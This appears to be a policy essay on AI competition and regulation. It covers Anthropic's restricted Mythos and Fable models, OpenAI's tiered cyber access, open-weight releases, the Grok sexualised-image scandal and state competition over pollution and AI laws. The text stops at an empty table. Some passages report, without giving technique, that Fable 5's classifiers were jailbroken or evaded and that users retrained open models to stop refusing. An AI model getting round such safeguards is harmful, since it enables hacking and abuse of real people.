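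Project Glasswing gave the model to defenders first. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use. It said that before releasing a model of this class to the public, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would test them first on a less capable model.

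Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused it of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. But the software developer Simon Willison judged the restriction necessary in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

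Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished between two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a program or take control of it. The researchers combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

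The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the free credits also let defenders search much more, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

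### What the rivals released

| Date in 2026 | Developer and model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security firms and researchers |
| Late April | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards |
| 7 May | OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 2 June | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
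| 9 June | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, after a US government order |
| 13 June | Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | Anyone, because Z.ai published the weights |
| 26 June | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners |
| 1 July | Anthropic, Fable 5 | The public again |
| 9 July | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | The public |
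| 14 August | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Trusted partners at first |
| By 8 December | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone, because Moonshot published the weights |

OpenAI used Anthropic's restriction as a selling point. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "democratized access" for thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI said it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It still checked users' identities and gave its most permissive model only to vetted users.

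OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a request to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit for use in a test environment but refused to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, wrote the exploit and ran it against a live target.

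OpenAI had started its access programme in February, before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of Mythos, so it didn't simply copy the idea. If anything, Anthropic moved toward OpenAI's design in October, when it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who could apply for the level that suited their work. Google joined Glasswing as a launch partner and offered Mythos to other participants through its cloud service.

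Early tests made OpenAI look closer to Anthropic than it was. At the end of April, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos in three. Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to catch up, and Axios wrote in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But those tests used an early version of Mythos. The institute later found that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5, and completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no model had done before. OpenAI's public release had therefore narrowed the gap but had not made Anthropic's restriction pointless.

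### From Mythos to Fable

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but in Fable 5 classifiers check each request. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or seems to be an attempt to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on its hacking tests. Those tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade them and didn't find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, although the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one.

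Anthropic had narrowed its restriction from a whole model to a set of skills, broadly as it had said in April it would. It announced that plan before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so the plan explains Anthropic's own release better than pressure from a rival does.

The speed is harder to explain. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later, Anthropic said its safeguards were ready. It had been improving them for months and had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch, so the earlier statement may have been out of date. But Anthropic also said it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards blocked too much. Competition and demand from paying customers are two obvious reasons for such a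 hurry.

The US government then imposed a stricter limit than any company had chosen. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more coding requests that were harmless.

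The order most hurt the company that had restricted its model. While the order was in force, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and expanded its partnerships in Europe, Asia and elsewhere, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI also reported a score of 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. The higher score was useful advertising, but it is weak evidence of greater skill because scores on the test are already close to the maximum possible, according to Epoch AI.

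Days later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners before any wider release, the first such request to an American AI company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but argued that the process shouldn't become the long-term default. Under the strong version of the ratchet argument, limits should become harder to impose as capable models spread. Yet officials who had generally left AI companies alone imposed two limits in a month, though neither lasted three weeks. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to test its future models, but that promise is voluntary.

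### Why published weights can't be recalled

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because every request passed through computers it controlled or could cut off. The same control lets a developer ban a user, fix a safeguard or watch for attacks.

A day after Fable 5 went offline, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The 744 billion weights take up about 744 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte. The model is far too large to run well on an ordinary computer, but it fits on a cheap hard drive, and anyone can rent servers powerful enough to run it. Other companies also offer such models from their own data centres. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as adding their computing capacity to the developer's. Once copies have spread, the developer can't see what people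 ask them, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

Stable Diffusion had already shown that a publisher can do little to withdraw a model after releasing it. Late in 2022 Stability AI trained a new version on data filtered to remove sexual images, but many users kept the old one. In 2024 Runway, the company that had published the popular version 1.5, deleted it from a major site for sharing models, but copies remained there under other accounts.

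Publishing one model doesn't oblige a developer to publish the next. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai, an open-weight developer, first offered GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, a restriction much like Anthropic's. By the end of September, Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, was warning that GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

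In independent tests reported on 8 December, the AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking the institute's new simulated company networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

Such a release permanently changes any calculation of marginal risk. On the severity scale that Anthropic and its partners have proposed, for example, a jailbreak counts as less severe if widely available tools can already do the same thing. The same hole in Fable 5's safeguards may therefore rate as less severe now than it would have in June. If the comparable model ran only on Moonshot's servers, Moonshot could withdraw it and the rating would rise again.

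This step can't be reversed, but the full loop also requires one company's release to cause another's. US controls on chip exports have left Chinese developers short of computing power, which Scientific American reports is one reason they find open weights attractive. They had that incentive whether or not Anthropic released Fable 5.

### Time for defenders

Restricting Mythos could still have been worthwhile even though the restriction was bound to end. Defenders can start repairing software as soon as they find a flaw, but attackers must also write an exploit, and Mythos had its clearest lead in writing exploits. The restriction kept this skill from attackers while Glasswing's partners searched their own code.

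By June the first 50 or so partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had earlier used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which automated tools had missed despite running the faulty line of code five million times. The developers of both programs fixed the flaws. One partner, Palo Alto Networks, said the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

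The head start was longest over open-weight models. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 was already close to Mythos at targeted bug-finding in June, but Mythos's advance in that skill was doubtful. On a wider set of hacking tasks, the AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 comparable to American models from four months earlier, before Mythos. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The Kimi result came eight months after Mythos Preview and six months after Mythos 5, which is consistent with his estimate.

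How defenders used the time is less certain. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming, reporting and repairing them, and anyone who finds an unrepaired flaw can still exploit it. Some of the progress also came from the free credits. Anthropic could have given defenders those credits while releasing the model to everyone, though attackers would then have had it too.

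OpenAI's complaint about gatekeeping has some merit. By June Anthropic had given about 200 organisations access, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Those without access had to rely on weaker models or wait for their suppliers to send fixes. Anthropic had warned in April that defending the world's computer systems might take years.

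## Sexualised images from Grok and the laws that followed

In December 2025, xAI released an image editor with few working limits. Within three weeks, three countries had blocked its chatbot, Grok, and others were investigating. This case may support the opposite of the ratchet argument, that deploying AI without limits makes the next limit easier to impose.

### What the tool allowed

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns. On 29 December X gave its users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. Musk joined in at first, reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

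xAI's written rules already banned pornographic images of real people and any sexualisation of children. What Grok lacked was a technical safeguard that reliably refused such requests.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With AI's help, it classified 12,995 images in the sample (65%) as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this scales up to about 3 million of all the images posted. CCDH also estimated that 23,338 sexualised images showed children. This implies about 101 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

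Sampling error hardly affects CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images, but its definition of "sexualised" does. CCDH counted underwear and swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH also didn't examine the original photographs or users' requests, or establish who had consented. The 3 million is therefore not a count of fake nudes or of victims. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) separately and conservatively estimated that Grok made 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Even if only a tenth of those were made without consent, that would be 20,000 a day.

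### Sixteen days to a partial fix

Journalists who first asked about the images received the reply "legacy media lies", according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify, but it also made undressing strangers in images part of a paid product. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called the change insulting.

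On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It blocked the creation of new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted by DW. The announcement covered Grok on X but not xAI's separate Grok app.

TechSpot reported that users could easily get around the fix. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit images still on the Grok platform. A month later, Jess Asato, a Labour MP, asked the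 High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (2026).

Even so, the scandal changed xAI's incentives. A strict filter would previously have driven away some users and weakened Musk's reputation for permissiveness, but by mid-January, operating without one could lead to fines and the loss of access to whole countries.

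### Investigations and blocks

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok first, and the Philippines followed. All three had restored access by early February, after X promised safeguards.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site. But Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services on which users share content with one another. On 3 February Ofcom concluded that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom could therefore examine what Grok posted on X, but it had much less power over a chatbot that shows an image only to the person who requested it.

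Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, still reports no finding about Grok. Ofcom found a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography, and X fixed it. Ofcom then dropped the child-protection part of the case for the time being to concentrate on illegal content.

On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok before deploying it in the EU. In the United States, California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop producing the images. Later that month, 35 attorneys general wrote to the company demanding stronger protection. All these officials responded to the scandal with powers that legislators had given them before it.

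### Which laws the scandal caused

Several laws against fake sexual images took effect in 2026, but most were under way before the Grok feature appeared.

| Measure | Position before 29 December 2025 | Effect of the scandal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British crime of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | Passed, but not in force | Speeded up | In force since 6 February |
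| British crime of making or supplying a nudification tool | Promised on 18 December | Possibly speeded up | In force since 29 June |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Absent from the Commission's proposal | New | In force since 2 December |
| US duty on platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours | Passed in May 2025 | None | In force since 19 May |

The first British offence is the clearest case of acceleration. Parliament created it in 2025, but ministers did not bring it into force straight away. Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) shows that the Ministry of Justice was asked about the delay on 5 January and replied on 19 January that it needed time to manage the law's effects. A minister had already signed the order to bring it into force by then. *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, attributes the decision to the Grok controversy.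 Westminster Brief's *Social Media* records that a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords asked why ministers had waited until people were victimised "on an industrial scale".

Britain would very likely have banned nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, even without Grok, though Grok probably added urgency. BBC News' *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps* (2025) reported the plan 11 days before X introduced its feature. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) traced the clause to that plan and to an amendment by another peer, Baroness Bertin.

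The offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, carries up to three years in prison. It applies if a reasonable person would consider that someone had made or supplied a program or service for creating fake intimate images. This clearly covers an app sold for undressing people, but it is less clear whether it covers a general image editor that many people misuse. The Act also gives suppliers a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent images without consent. A company with a general editor therefore has a reason to install safeguards, even if it doubts that a court would call its product a nudification tool.

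The EU ban is the strongest evidence that the scandal produced a new constraint. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an "omnibus" of amendments to the EU's AI Act, mainly to simplify and delay parts of it. The proposal did not ban nudification. Legislators added a ban in 2026, in an effort led by the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The ban also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers may not sell an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, against making this material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

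However, the ban may miss much of what Grok produced. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text, which for adults covers realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of the person in "sexually explicit activities". On a plain reading, that does not include an edit that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini. X's rule of 14 January was broader in that respect, but X can withdraw it at any time.

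In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 had already made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fake ones, and set the 48-hour deadline for platforms. On 13 January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make such images. The Senate had already passed the same bill in 2024, before Grok could edit photographs, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. Senators brought the bill back in response to Grok's images.

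### Competitors did not follow

There is little sign that large rival companies loosened their own limits on sexual images of real people, as they would have if the ratchet argument applied here. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still often sexualise photographs of them, even when told that the person had not consented. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused almost identical requests. Users had found ways in December to make Google's and OpenAI's tools put women in bikinis, but they were evading a limit that the companies still meant to keep.

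Other AI companies had little to gain from copying xAI. Few customers choose a general chatbot because it will digitally undress strangers in photos, and offering this drives away advertisers and risks prosecution. A rival's product puts pressure on a company to loosen its own limits only if customers the company wants to keep would switch to it.

Competition may have had more influence on sexual content that involves only consenting adults. In the summer of 2025, xAI introduced a flirtatious animated companion and a "spicy" mode for images and video. In August, OpenAI's Sam Altman gave ChatGPT's lack of a "sexbot avatar" as an example of putting users' interests ahead of growth. Two months later, he announced that verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. He described this as treating adults like adults, but the timing is also consistent with OpenAI responding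 to a rival with looser limits.

OpenAI then postponed the option more than once and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. People inside and outside the company had worried that children would get past the age checks and that users would become emotionally dependent. Those concerns differ from the harm Grok caused, so OpenAI's decision is weak evidence that the scandal frightened competitors. It does show that a company can announce a looser standard and abandon it before release, even while a rival keeps offering something similar.

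### What made the backlash effective

Apps for undressing women in photographs appeared around 2019, and governments had been trying to limit them ever since, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The victims were real people then too, and most of the public already thought the practice wrong. The difference at the end of 2025 was that a well-known company did it in public on a very large scale. CCDH could estimate the number of images only because Grok posted them on X. If Grok had sent each picture privately to the user who asked for it, CCDH would have had nothing to sample, and many of the women would never have known.

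Users also sexualised the likenesses of powerful people, including Kamala Harris and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, according to Engadget. Politicians could understand and believe the complaint without relying on a theory or forecast of AI risk.

The remedy was also obvious and required little sacrifice. Other companies' tools already refused such requests, and X introduced its main restriction within 16 days. Nobody had to give up image generation, let alone stop developing AI. British officials also had an unused law ready. The case fits Holden Karnofsky's observation that policymakers are more willing to require what companies already do.

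Slow harms lack most of these advantages. If chatbots gradually made people lonelier, no single conversation would prove it, and any lonely user might have become lonely for other reasons. Researchers would need years of data, and by then millions of people might rely on the product. Hidden misuse is also difficult, because someone who uses an AI model to plan a biological attack does so privately, and the victims cannot complain until the attack has happened.

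Almost everyone agrees that biological weapons are wrong, but people disagree about how likely an AI-assisted attack is and how much to spend on preventing it. For AI systems that escape human control, even the remedy is uncertain. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because the safeguards for the most dangerous models were so hard for one company to build.

Backlash also comes after the harm. X could remove a fake image, although this didn't undo the humiliation, and legislators could protect later victims. A catastrophe might leave no comparable chance to correct the mistake. Smaller accidents could provide a warning, but only if people recognised them as warnings. A demonstration can sometimes provide the warning instead, as when Amazon researchers' tests of Fable 5 led the US government to restrict it before anyone had reported an attack.

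### How far the new rules reach

The British offences and the EU ban cover sexual images and little else. A company could comply with all of them and still release a model that helps people hack hospitals. The EU omnibus that banned nudification also postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems by more than a year. Public anger about Grok made one limit easier to pass without making legislators stricter about AI in general.

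Britain has gone somewhat further. In February Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, which would close the gap that had left xAI outside Ofcom's powers. Those duties also cover material such as terrorist propaganda and encouragement of suicide. *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (TheyWorkForYou, 2026), a letter sent to Kendall that month with 48 signatures, called for rules to prevent harm before it occurs, though again only for sexual images.

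xAI also remained acceptable as a government supplier after the scandal. In February, while Ofcom, the European Commission and California were investigating Grok, xAI agreed to the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms for classified work.

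## Competition between governments over pollution and AI rules

A government can lose business to a more lenient neighbour, much as a company can lose customers to a less careful rival. If one US state makes factories install expensive filters, a company may build its next factory in a neighbouring state. Economists and political scientists have tested for this kind of competition over pollution rules, using decades of records from dozens of states. The evidence is much better than any yet available on AI laws.

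States have plenty of room to compete because, although the federal government writes most of the main pollution standards, state agencies do most of the enforcement. In 2003 they carried out 96% of the inspections and 88% of the punitive actions under the Clean Water Act (Konisky 2007, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*). A state that wants to please industry can therefore inspect less often without changing any law.

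### Do states follow their neighbours?

Researchers look for a race with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other things constant. The standard version, which Konisky sets out, is:

*E*<sub>it</sub> = δ Σ ω<sub>ijt</sub>*E*<sub>jt</sub> + β*X*<sub>it</sub> + *s*<sub>i</sub> + *y*<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

*E*<sub>it</sub> is how strict state *i* is in year *t*. The sum is the average strictness of the states that state *i* competes with, weighted by population, for example. *X* covers factors such as the state's income and politics, *s* accounts for lasting differences between states, and *y* accounts for changes that affect every state in the same year, such as a new president. ε is the unexplained remainder.

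The number δ measures how far a state follows its competitors. Suppose two states compete only with each other and δ is 0.5. If the first cuts 10 inspections a year for its own reasons, the second cuts 5, the first then cuts another 2.5, and so on until the first has cut about 13 and the second about 7. The closer δ is to 1, the larger the final cuts, as with *r* in the loop of AI deployments.

Estimating δ is difficult because states influence one another at the same time. Researchers therefore predict how strict each competitor's enforcement is from characteristics such as its income and population density, and use the prediction in place of the real figure. This works only if a competitor's income affects a state's enforcement solely through the competitor's own enforcement.

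A positive δ also doesn't show a race to the bottom, because δ can be positive when states copy strict neighbours. The race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that states follow laxer competitors and ignore stricter ones, so researchers test it by estimating the two responses separately.

There is a ratchet if states respond only to laxer neighbours, but not if they respond equally to changes in either direction. Suppose two states each carry out 100 inspections a year, and one drops to 80 before returning to 100. If the other matches half of any change, it drops to 90 and then returns to 100. If it responds only to laxer neighbours, it drops to 90 and stays there, because the first state is stricter once it returns to 100.

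### Up, down or both ways

Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet published an early test in 2002, based on manufacturers' spending on pollution control, adjusted for each state's mix of industries. *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods 2006) and *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) instead used counts of state officials' actions. Most of the details below come from *Environmental Federalism* (Millimet 2013), a survey of this research.

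| Study | Measure of strictness | States and years | When a state followed its competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet | Manufacturers' spending on pollution control | 48 states, 1977–1994 | Only when they were stricter |
| Woods | Violations and stop-work orders per surface mine | 23 states, 1987–1999 | Only when they were laxer |
| Konisky | Inspections and punishments under air, water and hazardous waste laws | States with authority to enforce each law, 1985–2000 | In both cases |

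Fredriksson and Millimet found that states responded to their immediate neighbours within two years and to more distant states within five. Konisky found that when competing states increased enforcement by 10%, a state increased its own by 5% to 15%, depending on the law and the type of action. The highest estimates are probably too high, because if states responded by more than 10%, they would amplify one another's changes without limit, which couldn't last.

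The studies disagree partly because they measured different things, namely spending on pollution control and inspections. A factory that has bought a filter may keep running it even if the state relaxes its rules, so spending could rise more easily than it falls. An agency can cut its inspections within a year, and few voters will notice. Woods also studied a single industry, while Konisky's figures combine many, which could hide increases in some industries and decreases in others.

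Konisky tested another explanation, that some states are more vulnerable to competition than others. If so, states with small, slow-growing or heavily polluting economies, or with factories that could easily move, should have followed their competitors more closely. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest. In several tests, the only states that responded to their competitors were those that should have felt the least pressure.

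Later research with more data supports the pessimists. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of state enforcement in surface mining and air pollution and found the asymmetric pattern that the theory predicts. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The best current evidence on enforcement therefore points to a downward ratchet. This evidence doesn't overturn the earlier finding on spending, since a state's factories can spend more on clean equipment while its inspectors make fewer visits.

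### Why states copy one another

Even a perfect estimate of δ wouldn't show why states copy each other. They may be competing for factories, but voters may also judge their governor against neighboring states, which economists call yardstick competition. Pollution that drifts across a border can also link two states' decisions. Millimet points out that all three explanations predict the same statistical result.

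In 2005, Konisky sent a survey to 1,459 senior managers in state environmental agencies, and about a third replied. More than 60% said other states' actions influenced their own state's. Almost 60% said concern about the effect on industry had been fairly or very important in discouraging a stricter standard, but only a little over 25% said the same about decisions to allow more pollution. Competition seems to block new limits more often than it removes old ones. This blocking effect matters to the argument about the next limit, but it is hard to detect with regressions.

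The officials may have overestimated the danger. Millimet concludes that pollution rules influence where the dirtiest industries locate, but that they cost most industries too little to matter much. A company can still influence a politician who believes its threat to leave.

A 1992 Supreme Court ruling changed how US states compete over hazardous waste. It barred them from taxing the disposal of waste from other states at a higher rate than their own. The economist Arik Levinson found strong evidence that states then began to respond to one another's tax rates. They could no longer use a special rate to deter waste from elsewhere, so their neighbours' rates mattered more.

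Many states have laws that bar their environmental agencies from setting stricter pollution limits than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. An agency that wants a stricter limit must first persuade the legislature to repeal the ban, which makes the limit harder to adopt.

Competition between states has not made American air steadily dirtier. In the 1980s the Reagan administration gave states more responsibility for pollution and cut the federal agencies' budgets, which should have intensified any race to weaken rules. Millimet reports that researchers found this did not raise emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and that spending to control them rose somewhat. Levinson found that states followed one another about as much after 1981 as before. National minimum standards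 remained in force throughout, which limited how far states could weaken their rules.

### The California effect

Sometimes the strictest state leads others to tighten their rules. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's rules on car exhaust. The economist Wallace Oates describes how California introduced emission standards for cars in 1967, which became the basis for later federal standards. Federal law has since let California set stricter standards than the national ones, with permission from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and other states may adopt California's standards.

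A California pollution rule for cars applies to every car sold in the state, so a carmaker can't avoid it by moving its factory to Texas. It can only stop selling in California, build a separate model for California, or make all its cars meet California's standard.

Whether a company builds one clean model for every market depends on the share of its sales under the strict rule. Suppose a company sells a million cars a year, 10% of them in California, and can meet the state's standard for $200 a car. Cleaning up only the Californian cars costs $20 million, and cleaning up all of them costs $200 million. The company will make one clean model for everyone only if running two production lines would cost it more than the $180 million difference. If other states copy California until 40% of the company's sales are under the strict rule, the difference falls to $120 million. Each state that joins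 reduces the extra cost of building every car to the strict standard and gives the company less reason to fight the rule elsewhere.

Carmakers may even ask for national regulation. They supported the first federal law on car emissions, in 1965, because several states had adopted their own strict rules or were about to. Millimet notes that these states could be strict because most of the cost fell on companies and workers elsewhere. A state that makes few cars gets cleaner air, while much of the cost falls on Michigan.

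A rule on how a factory operates works differently because it applies only to factories inside the state. A steelmaker that moves away can still sell steel there, so the size of the state's market gives the state no influence over pollution elsewhere. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, tested whether California's lead extended to companies' overall spending on pollution control. They found that California played at best a minor role, and its immediate neighbours didn't seem to treat it as a guide. Oates observes that some states regulate pesticides more strictly than federal rules require, and those stricter state rules usually concern products too.

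Buyers can blur the distinction by asking how a supplier works. ISO 14001, for example, is a voluntary standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* cites research linking the standard's spread to a country's major export markets. Buyers' questions give a factory abroad a reason to change its methods, even though foreign inspectors can't enter it.

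The California effect also depends on the national government allowing it. In June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions revoking the EPA's permission for several of California's vehicle rules, weeks after Congress passed them. One of these rules, which many states had adopted, would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California sued over the revocation.

### The same bank under two supervisors

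With pollution, researchers have to compare states with different industries. Banking offers a cleaner comparison because state and federal supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used these rotations in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Both sets of supervisors rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). A bank's condition rarely changes much between examinations, so a consistent difference between state and federal ratings must come largely from the supervisors.

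Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital to absorb losses when under federal examination. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

Agarwal and his colleagues attributed the leniency mainly to state supervisors giving more weight to the local economy, and partly to a shortage of resources. They found no support for the idea that state officials were protecting their own interests, such as future jobs in banks. The leniency could be mistaken for competition for customers, since a state-chartered bank can switch to a national charter and stop paying the state's fees. Two governments can thus have different standards for years without competing to loosen them, and a gap between the standards isn't evidence that one government caused the other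 to loosen.

Some banks chose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its bank's federal supervisor to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which many considered more lenient and which depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year. Congress abolished the agency in the reforms that followed the financial crisis, so competition between supervisors ended in a tighter system only after a disaster.

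### Four attempts at a state AI law

California tried to regulate the most powerful AI models in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. In Vogel's terms, OpenAI was treating the bill as a rule for factories, while Wiener was treating it as a rule for cars.

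Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost when a smaller model might be just as dangerous in a sensitive use. He also stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Much of the bill's cost would therefore have fallen on the state's own industry, unlike the cost of a rule on cars made in Michigan.

A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. The table compares the vetoed bill with the two laws.

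| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
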